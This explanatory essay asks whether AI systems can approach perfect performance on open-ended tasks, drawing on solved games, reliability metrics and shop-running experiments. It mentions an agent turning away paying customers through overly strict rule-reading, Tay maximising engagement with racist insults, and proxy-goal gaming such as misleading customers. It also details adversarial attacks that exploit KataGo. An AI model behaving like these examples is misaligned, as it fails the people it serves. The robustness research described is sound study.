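# Whether highly capable AI systems can achieve near-perfect performance in open-ended tasks

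## What counts as perfect, near-perfect and superhuman

A computer performs a task perfectly when nothing could improve the result, and programs can do this for a few simple tasks. A program for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can work through every way the game might continue and always choose a move that avoids defeat. An AI assistant asked to make a small company profitable has no such procedure. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real settings, opened a shop and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. (An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email or a payment card.) Luna had $100,000 and a single instruction to turn the money into a profitable business. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that after four months Luna was down $62,000 and had approved every request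 for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

Luna's losses are weak evidence about what machines can ever do. The founders wanted to find out where the agent fails rather than earn retail margins, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier experiment with a small shop in the company's own office, also lost money at first, and newer models and tools later made it profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. But making a profit does not mean a shop is perfectly run, and it is hard to say what a perfectly run shop would be.

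### Distance from the ideal and distance from people

A system is perfect at a task if it always gets the best result obtainable. In a game, this means always choosing a move that keeps the best result the player can guarantee against any opponent, which is called perfect play. A game is solved when someone has proved what its result is under perfect play. Noughts and crosses is a draw under perfect play, so a program that draws every game against a careful child has made no mistake.

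Outside games, what counts as "obtainable" depends on whether a decision is judged with hindsight or by the information available at the time. Suppose a shopkeeper orders sun hats because the forecast is good, and it rains for a week. The order was an error in hindsight, but it may have been the best choice given what anyone could have known that day. A system could make no errors by the standard of available information and still regularly produce results that disappoint its owner.

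A system is near-perfect when its error rate is so low that further improvement would make no practical difference for the use in question. The term therefore means little unless the writer states both the rate and the use. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public comparison of AI agents, moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant because a person reviews the output. For an agent that handles customers or manages a database alone, the Princeton team regards 90% success as unacceptable when nobody can predict which 10% will fail.

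A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best people, but it can still be far from perfect. For example, a test might consist of 100 board positions, each with exactly one move that keeps the win. If the world champion finds that move in 60 positions and a program finds it in 80, the program is superhuman but still gets 20 wrong.

Real chess shows why the two distances need different measurements. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the best chess programs have Elo ratings above 3600, while the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2882. Elo ratings come from results against other players and have no maximum, so a lead of more than 700 points measures how far a program is above Carlsen but not how far it is from perfect play. Stafford also describes a study of 125 years of professional games that counted how often players chose the "optimal"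 move, defined as the move the chess program Stockfish rated best. That is a sensible way to grade people, but it cannot detect Stockfish's own mistakes.

Performance can also be perfect without being superhuman. *Relative ability*, a wiki entry on levels of machine performance, gives the example of noughts and crosses, which people learn to play perfectly after a little practice. The entry also allows for a program whose play shocks human masters but that still makes some moves those masters can see are wrong. It gives no error counts for such a program, so this describes only what the definitions permit.

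Some writers use "superhuman" more loosely. The newsletter One Useful Thing, for example, has applied it to systems that are better than most humans. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles where the average paid online worker scored about 64%. o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) in all, while a person could solve a puzzle for about $5. Whether o3's result counts as beating people depends on which people it is compared with and how much money can be spent running it.

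### What makes a task open-ended

Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so anyone can list the legal moves. The effect of each move is certain, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. An open-ended task lacks some or all of these features: a fixed set of actions, an exact model of their effects, full information about the situation, and an agreed final score. Luna could have stocked almost anything. No formula gave the sales of a new greeting card, and Luna lacked much of the information that mattered, such as what passers-by wanted and whether an employee would turn up.

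Profit can serve as the shop's final score, but the result depends on when the money is counted. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a later test by the same company, AI models started 15 real businesses and every one lost money. The businesses ran for only 77 hours, with $1,000 each and no human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours very strictly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203 per business but made 11 of the 12 sales. Five businesses per model over three days are too few to rank the models. Even with a larger sample, counting the money after three days would reward a model for doing nothing.

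The four features come in degrees, and test designers can add them back one at a time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The score is unambiguous because it is the final bank balance, but the agent still faces dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, but this does not establish what perfect play would earn.

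*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents on conversations with simulated customers, who may phrase a request in any number of ways. The researchers wrote each customer's instructions so that the company's rules allow only one correct final state of the database, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find leftover ambiguities. An agent passes if its final database matches the correct one and it gave the customer the required information. The researchers concede that an agent can get full marks despite breaking the rules, for example by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm it.

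Closing a task in this way makes it measurable, but also removes part of the difficulty, which is working out what the person wanted. A model can be good at solving problems but bad at this. For example, Zvi's review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted done. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but a test with a single permitted outcome would be unlikely to reveal such a weakness.

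### Nines and repeated attempts

Engineers often state reliability in nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the error rate tenfold. (In general, a system with error rate *e* has −log₁₀ *e* nines.) A service that handles a million requests a day gets 10,000 of them wrong at two nines and 10 at five. These gains can look small as percentages. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points, but it removes nine of every ten remaining failures.

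A single success rate also leaves out what happens when the system tries the same task again. Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, and Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for jobs such as customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

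pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 99.99% (1 − 0.1⁴), and the chance that all four succeed is 65.6% (0.9⁴). The same system therefore has four nines of reliability when one success is enough, but less than one nine when every attempt must succeed.

The right measure depends on whether the successful attempts can be identified. If a programmer has reliable tests, one success in four runs is enough, because the tests show which runs to discard. An agent that issues refunds needs to succeed every time, because a customer whose refund went to a stranger isn't helped by three other attempts that would have worked. *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses the two measures as upper and lower bounds on performance, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) takes a wide gap between them as a sign that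 success depends heavily on chance in how the agent explores the problem.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, so using them with a success rate averaged over many tasks can mislead. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts on a test. If every task is equally hard for it, pass^4 is 65.6%, as above. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, pass^4 and pass@4 are both 90%, and no number of retries will help. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, calculate the measure for each task before taking the average.

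Testers do not know p in advance and have to estimate it from repeated runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain only successes. For an agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, this is 3,060 of 4,845 groups, or 63.2%, compared with 65.6% from 0.9⁴. Even 20 successes in 20 runs do not establish a success rate of exactly 100%, because an agent whose true rate is 90% will produce that result about 12% of the time.

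OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and statistical analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the attempts were independent, its average success rate on a single attempt was between 62.5% (if it always passes some questions and always fails the rest) and about 91% (if all the questions are equally hard for it). The Princeton team found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k in every model it compared. It also found that over 24 months of model development, reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks but barely on open-ended ones.

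### Three claims about limits

People who doubt that machines can be flawless may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need different evidence.

- **No system can be perfect.** It would be enough to show that the right choice sometimes depends on a fact nobody can learn in time, or on a calculation too large for any computer.
- **No system can be near-perfect.** This needs a floor under the error rate, measured or derived, and a use for which that floor is too high.
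- **No system can be much better than people.** Here the evidence would be that the best people already do about as well as the available information and time allow.

The claim that perfection is impossible can be true and hardly matter. If errors can fall to one in a billion and no further, few users would notice. The claim about people is the most independent of the three. Suppose experts go wrong in 20% of cases and the best possible system would go wrong in 5%. No one could then build a perfect system, and 5% is too high for many uses, but a machine could still make only a quarter as many mistakes as the experts. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, perfection is easy, but no machine can do better than a careful adult.

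Yudkowsky warns in *Superintelligent* that a system can be imperfect and still far better than people. He grants that a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have limits. It could not win at noughts and crosses against a competent opponent, and it might be unable to estimate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. He compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still hot enough to make a flame-retardant suit useless. He also argues that a person should not expect to know whether the system's estimate of the hydrogen atoms will be too high or too low, because the system could take account of any reason the person could give.

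This argument refutes a bad inference, but it does not show how far performance in any particular task could exceed that of people. Sotala treats that as a separate question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* In chess, the gap is large. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) even argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen is good at chess only in comparison with other people, because a program that plays far better is no longer hard to write. Chess alone cannot show how large the gap could be in medicine or shopkeeping, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that most tasks are unlike chess.

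## How games are solved, and how far the best engines are from perfect play

Measuring how far a program is from perfect play requires knowing what perfect play is. For a small game, backward induction can find it by working back from the final positions to the first move.

Suppose White moves once, Black replies once, and the game ends. White can play A or B. After A, Black has one reply that loses and one that wins. After B, Black has one reply that loses and one that draws. Black will take the win after A and the draw after B, so White should play B, and the game is a draw under perfect play. If a White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1, the value v of any position p is

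v(p) = the largest v(q), if White is to move

v(p) = the smallest v(q), if Black is to move

where q stands for each position that one move can reach.

A proof can skip much of the game tree. Once White knows that move B draws, a single winning reply for Black is enough to reject move A, without checking the other replies. The alpha-beta algorithm uses this shortcut throughout the tree. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that with b moves in each position and a depth of d moves, a full search covers about b^d positions, while alpha-beta covers about b^(d/2) in the best case. For eight moves per position and a depth of 20, this cuts about a billion billion positions to about a billion.

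Retrograde analysis applies the same reasoning to every position of some kind and stores the answers in a table. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one or two stones can win immediately. A player who faces three loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three, a player who faces six loses, and so on.

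To solve chess endgames, programmers start with the checkmates, which are losses for the player to move. They then mark a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captured pieces never return, so programmers can use tables for fewer pieces to build tables for more. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, and that anyone can look up the answers online in a free set completed by Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man.

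### Checkers and Othello

Game researchers distinguish three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know its result under perfect play but not a strategy for reaching it. It is weakly solved if they know such a strategy from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know the result for every position that can arise.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work in 1989 and announced in 2007 that the game is a draw with perfect play, which makes it weakly solved. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they halted the work from 1996 to 2001 because the problem was still too hard, although Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes 18 years of computing night and day. The tables for up to eight pieces had taken seven years to compute by 1996, but the same job took a month in 2001.

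The team worked from both ends of the game. Retrograde analysis gave the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. A search from the opening then followed lines of play until they reached those positions, which happens fairly soon because checkers forces players to capture. To decide where to search first, the team provisionally treated a position as won if its playing program, Chinook, scored it above some threshold. It completed the proof on that assumption, then raised the threshold and repeated the process until no assumptions remained. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, a tiny part of the game. This was enough because a player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good move in each position they reach, although they need an answer to everything the opponent might do.

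The result was unsurprising, since grandmasters had suspected a draw for decades. Some people had also come very close to perfect results without a proof. Marion Tinsley, whom the team calls the greatest player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

Othello is larger, with about 10^28 positions on the standard board. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims that it too is weakly solved and is a draw. He first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same and leaving out those with no legal move. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each, then picked 2,587 whose values, if the estimates were right, would prove that the whole game is a draw. To check those estimates, he used a modified Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The program reported searching about 1.5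 × 10^18 positions in total, or at most one in every 6.6 billion positions in the game.

Much of that effort went into positions where one side was clearly winning. Takizawa found that these took up so much of the work that a proof that skipped them and trusted the estimate could not count as even an approximate solution. Some were slow to solve, possibly because Edax's estimates are poor in positions that rarely occur in real games.

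Both proofs could also contain errors. Schaeffer and colleagues guarded against programming bugs and corrupted data by checking all their results, and other researchers verified some of the computations. Takizawa relied mostly on error-correcting memory, and he published his code and results so that others could repeat the work. Both argue that an isolated error would be very unlikely to change the final result. This is plausible, but it still leaves a tiny chance of error.

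A weak solution also doesn't guarantee perfect play in the sense used here, because the program may not get the best result available after its opponent makes a mistake. If Takizawa's proof is right, his program never loses, but it may miss a win after the opponent blunders. The checkers program may also miss such wins. Takizawa proposes the name "semi-strong solving" for software that also makes the best move after such mistakes, and says he has not achieved it.

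### Why the method stops

The number of positions grows much faster than computers improve. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number for Go at about 10^172, and the other figures below come from the checkers and Othello papers.

| Game | Positions, roughly | What is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 10^14 | The game from its starting position |
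| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | The game from its starting position (2007) |
| Othello | 10^28 | The game from its starting position, according to Takizawa (2023) |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Endgames with up to seven pieces |
| Go | 10^172 | Small boards and some special endgames |

The number of positions in a game overstates the work needed to solve it, as the Othello search shows. In both checkers and Othello, the forward search covered roughly 10,000 times the square root of the number of positions. If chess followed this pattern, solving it would require searching between 10^24 and 10^29 positions, at least several hundred thousand times as many as in the Othello search. Go would require about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). Two games are weak evidence for a pattern, but no plausible correction would make the search feasible for Go. Takizawa thinks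 chess might be the next great challenge and may need a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that computing perfect play for chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. This rules out an efficient method that works on boards of every size, but it doesn't rule out solving the ordinary 8 × 8 game. Robson proved a similar result for n × n checkers in 1984, and Schaeffer's team still solved the 8 × 8 game in 2007.

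### Poker and the meaning of "essentially solved"

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a perfect strategy has to be unpredictable. A player who bets only with good cards reveals them by betting. Perfect play therefore means mixing actions at random, in proportions that no opponent can exploit.

A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would win against it, on average, than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player chooses each option a third of the time, and no opponent can expect to win more than they lose. Suppose someone instead plays rock 40% of the time and the other options 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%. If a player gains one point for a win and loses one for a loss, the strategy's exploitability is 0.1 points per round.

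Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, applied this standard to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program improved by playing against itself and adjusting towards the actions it would have done better to choose. They then calculated how much a perfect opponent could win from the final strategy. The answer was 0.000986 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game.)

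Because the exploitability isn't zero, the team called the game "essentially" solved. They explained the term with the example of an opponent who knows the program's strategy and plays the perfect counter to it for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the opponent would expect to win about 61,000 big blinds, at 0.001 per hand. But if the standard deviation of each hand's result is about five big blinds, the standard deviation of the lifetime total is about 39,000. Even this opponent would have roughly a 6% chance of finishing without a profit, so a lifetime of results could not reliably distinguish the program from a perfect player.

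This is a good model of near-perfection for other tasks because it specifies both a loss rate, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand, and a use, a lifetime of play against one person. The result also covers the worst possible opponent, so it doesn't depend on which opponents the testers tried. Few tasks allow such a calculation. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, and that researchers can only search for opponents that do well. Finding one proves that exploitability is at least a certain amount, but a failed search doesn't rule out a better opponent.

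### Superhuman programs against exact answers

The strongest chess and Go programs beat everyone, but their designers, unlike the poker program's, have no proof of how well they play. One sign of imperfection is that when a program plays itself repeatedly from the same starting position, each colour sometimes wins, which can't happen under perfect play.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used endgame tables to measure directly how far Leela Chess Zero is from perfect play. Leela is an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network evaluates a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. A search then explores promising lines and can overrule the network's first choice. The researchers tested two networks, with and without search. With search, the strong one was rated 3062, above any human. The weak one, from an early stage of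 training, was rated 1717.

A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Slow wins were fine, and the researchers left out positions that were already lost. Haque, Husna and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Martin Müller, summarise the results:

- **Three pieces:** The weak network made a few mistakes when it played without search.
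- **Four pieces:** The strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than the weak one. Some remained, and search corrected most but not all of them.
- **Five pieces:** The tests used king, queen and rook against king and queen, with 683,022 won positions and 147,694 drawn ones. Leela found the draws much harder to hold than the wins, and more search again helped a great deal.

The remaining errors tended to be in hard positions. The researchers measured difficulty by how many moves of best play it takes for the difference between a good move and a bad one to lead to checkmate. A small search removed every error in positions where that number was below 35. In one harder position, for example, two king moves win and a third only draws, but both the network and a small search chose the third. The search switched to a winning move only after simulating 12,000 lines.

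These figures aren't error rates for real games, because the tests counted positions equally, including many that would not arise in sensible play, and the program ran on modest hardware. In a real game, an engine can also look up the answer in the table. Still, the results show that a program far above human strength can misplay positions with four pieces on the board, and nobody can run the same check on the much more complicated positions earlier in the game.

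Go needs a different test, because its board fills up as the game goes on and endgame tables are impractical. Late in some games, the board splits into regions that don't affect each other. Combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, provides a way to value each region and combine the values to find the best move on the whole board. Müller's group used this method to build an exact solver and compared it with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

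One test used 120 positions in which White wins by half a point under perfect play. When an exact solver played White against KataGo, it won all 120 games. When KataGo played White with a small search of 100 positions per move, it won 109 and lost 11, so it lost about 9% of the games it started from a winning position.

More search helped much less than in chess. Going from 100 to over 100,000 positions per move gave small and inconsistent gains. In one case, the network assigned a 10% probability to the only winning move, and 35%, 17% and 11% to three losing moves. A search of 200,000 positions never found the winning move, and KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed between 30% and 34% when the correct figure was 100%. The problems came from a collection designed so that half a point decides the game, which exaggerates how often such errors matter, and a human professional might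 well do worse on them. But the results are evidence against the idea that a strong program always approaches perfect play if it has more time to search.

### Opponents trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues looked for gross errors, rather than subtle ones like a half-point slip in a puzzle, by training programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played ordinary legal moves, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network to see which moves were likely in any position. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so its training did not reward general skill at Go.

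The first adversary exploited a loophole by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a fixed rule that blocked early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against KataGo.

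They trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and it found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. With a search of 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best people, yet the adversary beat the original program in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

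KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, and often lowered the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. A single number can't describe playing strength here, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

People can also use the trick without computer help. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo is therefore not "efficient" in Yudkowsky's sense, which requires that people be unable to spot its mistakes in advance.

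Exploitability measures the size of the failure. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would win at least half of its games against anyone. An opponent who wins 97% of games under the same conditions proves that the program falls at least 47 percentage points short of this guarantee. The Go experiments therefore established a large minimum loss, whereas the poker team calculated the maximum possible loss for its program and found it negligible.

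### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it began winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. The first was the developer's approach, which they checked on networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they trained attackers and defenders in turn. The third was a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from neighbouring points, and they thought this might explain why it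 misjudged large rings. They therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Beyond the Board*, an article from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, reports another result for the December 2023 network with more search.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
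| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
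| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attackers differ from row to row, and some had much more training than others, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean KataGo got worse. All the attacks in the table are variants of the same ring capture. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

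Defending against any one known attacker took little computing, and the nine-round defender beat every earlier attacker most of the time. One new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defender learned to stop particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea. People see little difference between the versions and find them all about equally easy to stop. In the arms race between attackers and defenders, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that ways to generate attacks with less computing might eventually make a complete defence possible.

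Since the transformer was also vulnerable, they suspect that the cause is how these programs train. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who tries the ring, and so never learns to judge it. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a network that alternates the convolutional and transformer designs. In games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat a convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. Both networks had learned from human games, so the comparison suggests that design makes some difference. But the adversary had not trained against the mixed network, and the experiments by Tseng and colleagues show that results can change a lot once an attacker trains against a new defence.

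The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions. They still show that a program can be very strong on average and make gross errors. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. In a sample of ordinary games, KataGo would have appeared almost never to blunder, because ordinary opponents don't steer towards rings. Suppose a program misplays one type of position that comes up once in a million games. Its record against ordinary opponents would be almost flawless, but it could lose nearly every game to someone who knows how to reach that position.

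KataGo may be near-perfect for someone who wants a practice partner, despite its weakness to the ring, but such a weakness would matter in a program that trades against hostile competitors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and the defender is already far better than any person. Programs can also train on an exact simulation of Go, which many real problems lack, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

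## What changes when a task has no fixed rules or final score

The strongest Go programs learned through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves and learning from who wins. According to Quanta Magazine, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and later won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play needs fixed rules, a simulator that shows exactly what each move does, unlimited retries, and a final score, none of which is fully available to a program learning to run a small shop.

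### What the shop lacks

Nobody can list everything a shopkeeper like Luna could do. Language models partly get around this, because they can suggest actions that no programmer thought of. But even if an action works well, nobody can check that it was the best one, because a better one may never have been suggested. The rules also change. A price that worked in March may fail in April if a competitor opens across the street.

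A computer can work out the position after a Go move exactly and almost instantly, but the shop's program has to estimate how many customers a higher price would drive away. These estimates contain errors, and a program that looks for the best option tends to pick one whose profit it has overestimated. Suppose it compares ten prices that would all earn the same profit, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $100 a week. On average, the highest forecast will be $154 a week too high. With 100 prices, it will be $251 too high. More search usually improves the choice of move in chess, but in this example comparing more prices increases the overestimate without raising the shop's profit.

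A Go program can lose millions of games and keep learning, but a shop that goes bankrupt can't try again. Even safe experiments can take a long time. Suppose a new way of ordering stock would raise average daily profit by 2%, and profit normally varies by about 30% from day to day. For the improvement to be twice its standard error, the owner would have to try each method for about 1,800 days, or nearly ten years in all, and the customers would have changed by then. A chain with 100 similar shops could finish in five weeks, so the number of retries depends on whether the learner runs one shop or many.

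Without a final score, the programmer has to choose a substitute, and the program may maximise it in ways nobody wanted. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to engage people. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that racist insults turned out to be the best way for Tay to do this. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. A program that maximises a shop's profit this month could do so by skipping repairs or misleading customers.

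Some valuable work is much closer to a game. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that programming resembles a game because it has clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. They think this helps explain why AI models do so well at it. Formal mathematics is closer still, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

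### Whether simulation can replace experience

Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that real problems differ from chess mainly in the number of possible moves. The world follows physical laws just as chess pieces follow rules, and neural networks already handle games with far too many positions to search. On this view, engineers could simulate the world and let a program practise there, as AlphaZero practised chess.

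Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter, responds in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He accepts that the method works for some physical tasks. For example, OpenAI trained software in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the skill carried over to a real hand, with some caveats. The simulation only had to be close enough to reality for the skill to transfer. Lee argues that this becomes much harder for complex tasks, and gives several reasons:

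- **People are hard to simulate.** A simulator for self-driving cars has to predict what a police officer directing traffic will do, which depends on the officer's brain as well as their body.
- **Important facts are hidden.** A military planner can't deduce from the laws of physics how many troops the other side has, or how good their morale is.
- **Designers leave out problems they don't know about.** Fuel sloshing around in a tank can make a rocket veer off course. Engineers who understood this well enough to simulate it could probably design the rocket to avoid it.

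Lee concludes that engineers need real-world data to build a good simulator, so simulation can't replace the slow work of collecting it. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, but it also had 20 million miles of real driving to check the simulator against.

The point about hidden facts is the strongest objection to King's argument, because it would hold even with unlimited computing power and a complete theory of physics. A simulation needs a starting position, and nobody can observe the state of the world as they can a chessboard. But Lee's essay doesn't show that systems trained this way must stay close to human level. Lee reports that Waymo's cars already crashed much less often than the average human driver, although at the time they still struggled with unusual traffic and directions from police. An imperfect simulator and a lot of real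 data were enough to achieve that crash rate, but they can't guarantee perfect performance, because the best strategy in the simulator may not be the best one outside it.

A lot also depends on how quickly people can find and correct a simulator's mistakes. Waymo can compare its simulator with real traffic every day, while China, in Lee's example, can't practise invading Taiwan. A shop owner is somewhere in between. They will know within days whether a discount increased sales as forecast, but may need years to learn whether frequent discounts have led customers to stop paying full price.

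### When nobody can say what perfect means

More data won't show which result is best if people haven't decided what they want. Suppose one manager earns a shop $70,000 a year but half the staff leave, while another earns $60,000 and everyone stays. An owner who cares about both profit and staff may have no exact amount of profit she would give up to keep staff, in which case there is no fact about which manager did better. A third manager who earns $50,000 and loses half the staff has still clearly done worse than both. A system can therefore avoid clear mistakes even in a task where no result counts as perfect.

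Testers often handle vague goals by asking experts to grade the work, but experts disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

This disagreement limits how well any system could predict a committee's decisions. A system that copied the other committee would be right 75% of the time. It could do better if it knew each paper's chance of acceptance and always predicted the likelier outcome. Suppose the likelier outcome has the same probability m for every paper. Two independent committees agree if both reach the likelier decision or both reach the other one, so

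m² + (1 − m)² = 0.75

which gives m ≈ 0.854. Even a system that knew every paper's chances exactly would match the committee only 85% of the time.

The limit is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the papers. Suppose half are clear cases and each committee in effect flips a coin for the rest. The committees still agree on 75% of papers (all of the clear ones and half of the others), but the best possible prediction is also right only 75% of the time. Every other mixture gives a limit between 75% and 85%.

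Whether extra graders raise the limit depends on how m varies across papers. If m is 0.854 for every paper, a majority vote of three committees gives the likelier decision 94% of the time, so the limit rises from 85% to 94%. In the other example, the limit stays at 75% because a majority vote of coin flips is still a coin flip. A system could beat these limits if it had information about a particular committee's tastes, but the higher score would reflect skill at pleasing those judges rather than better research.

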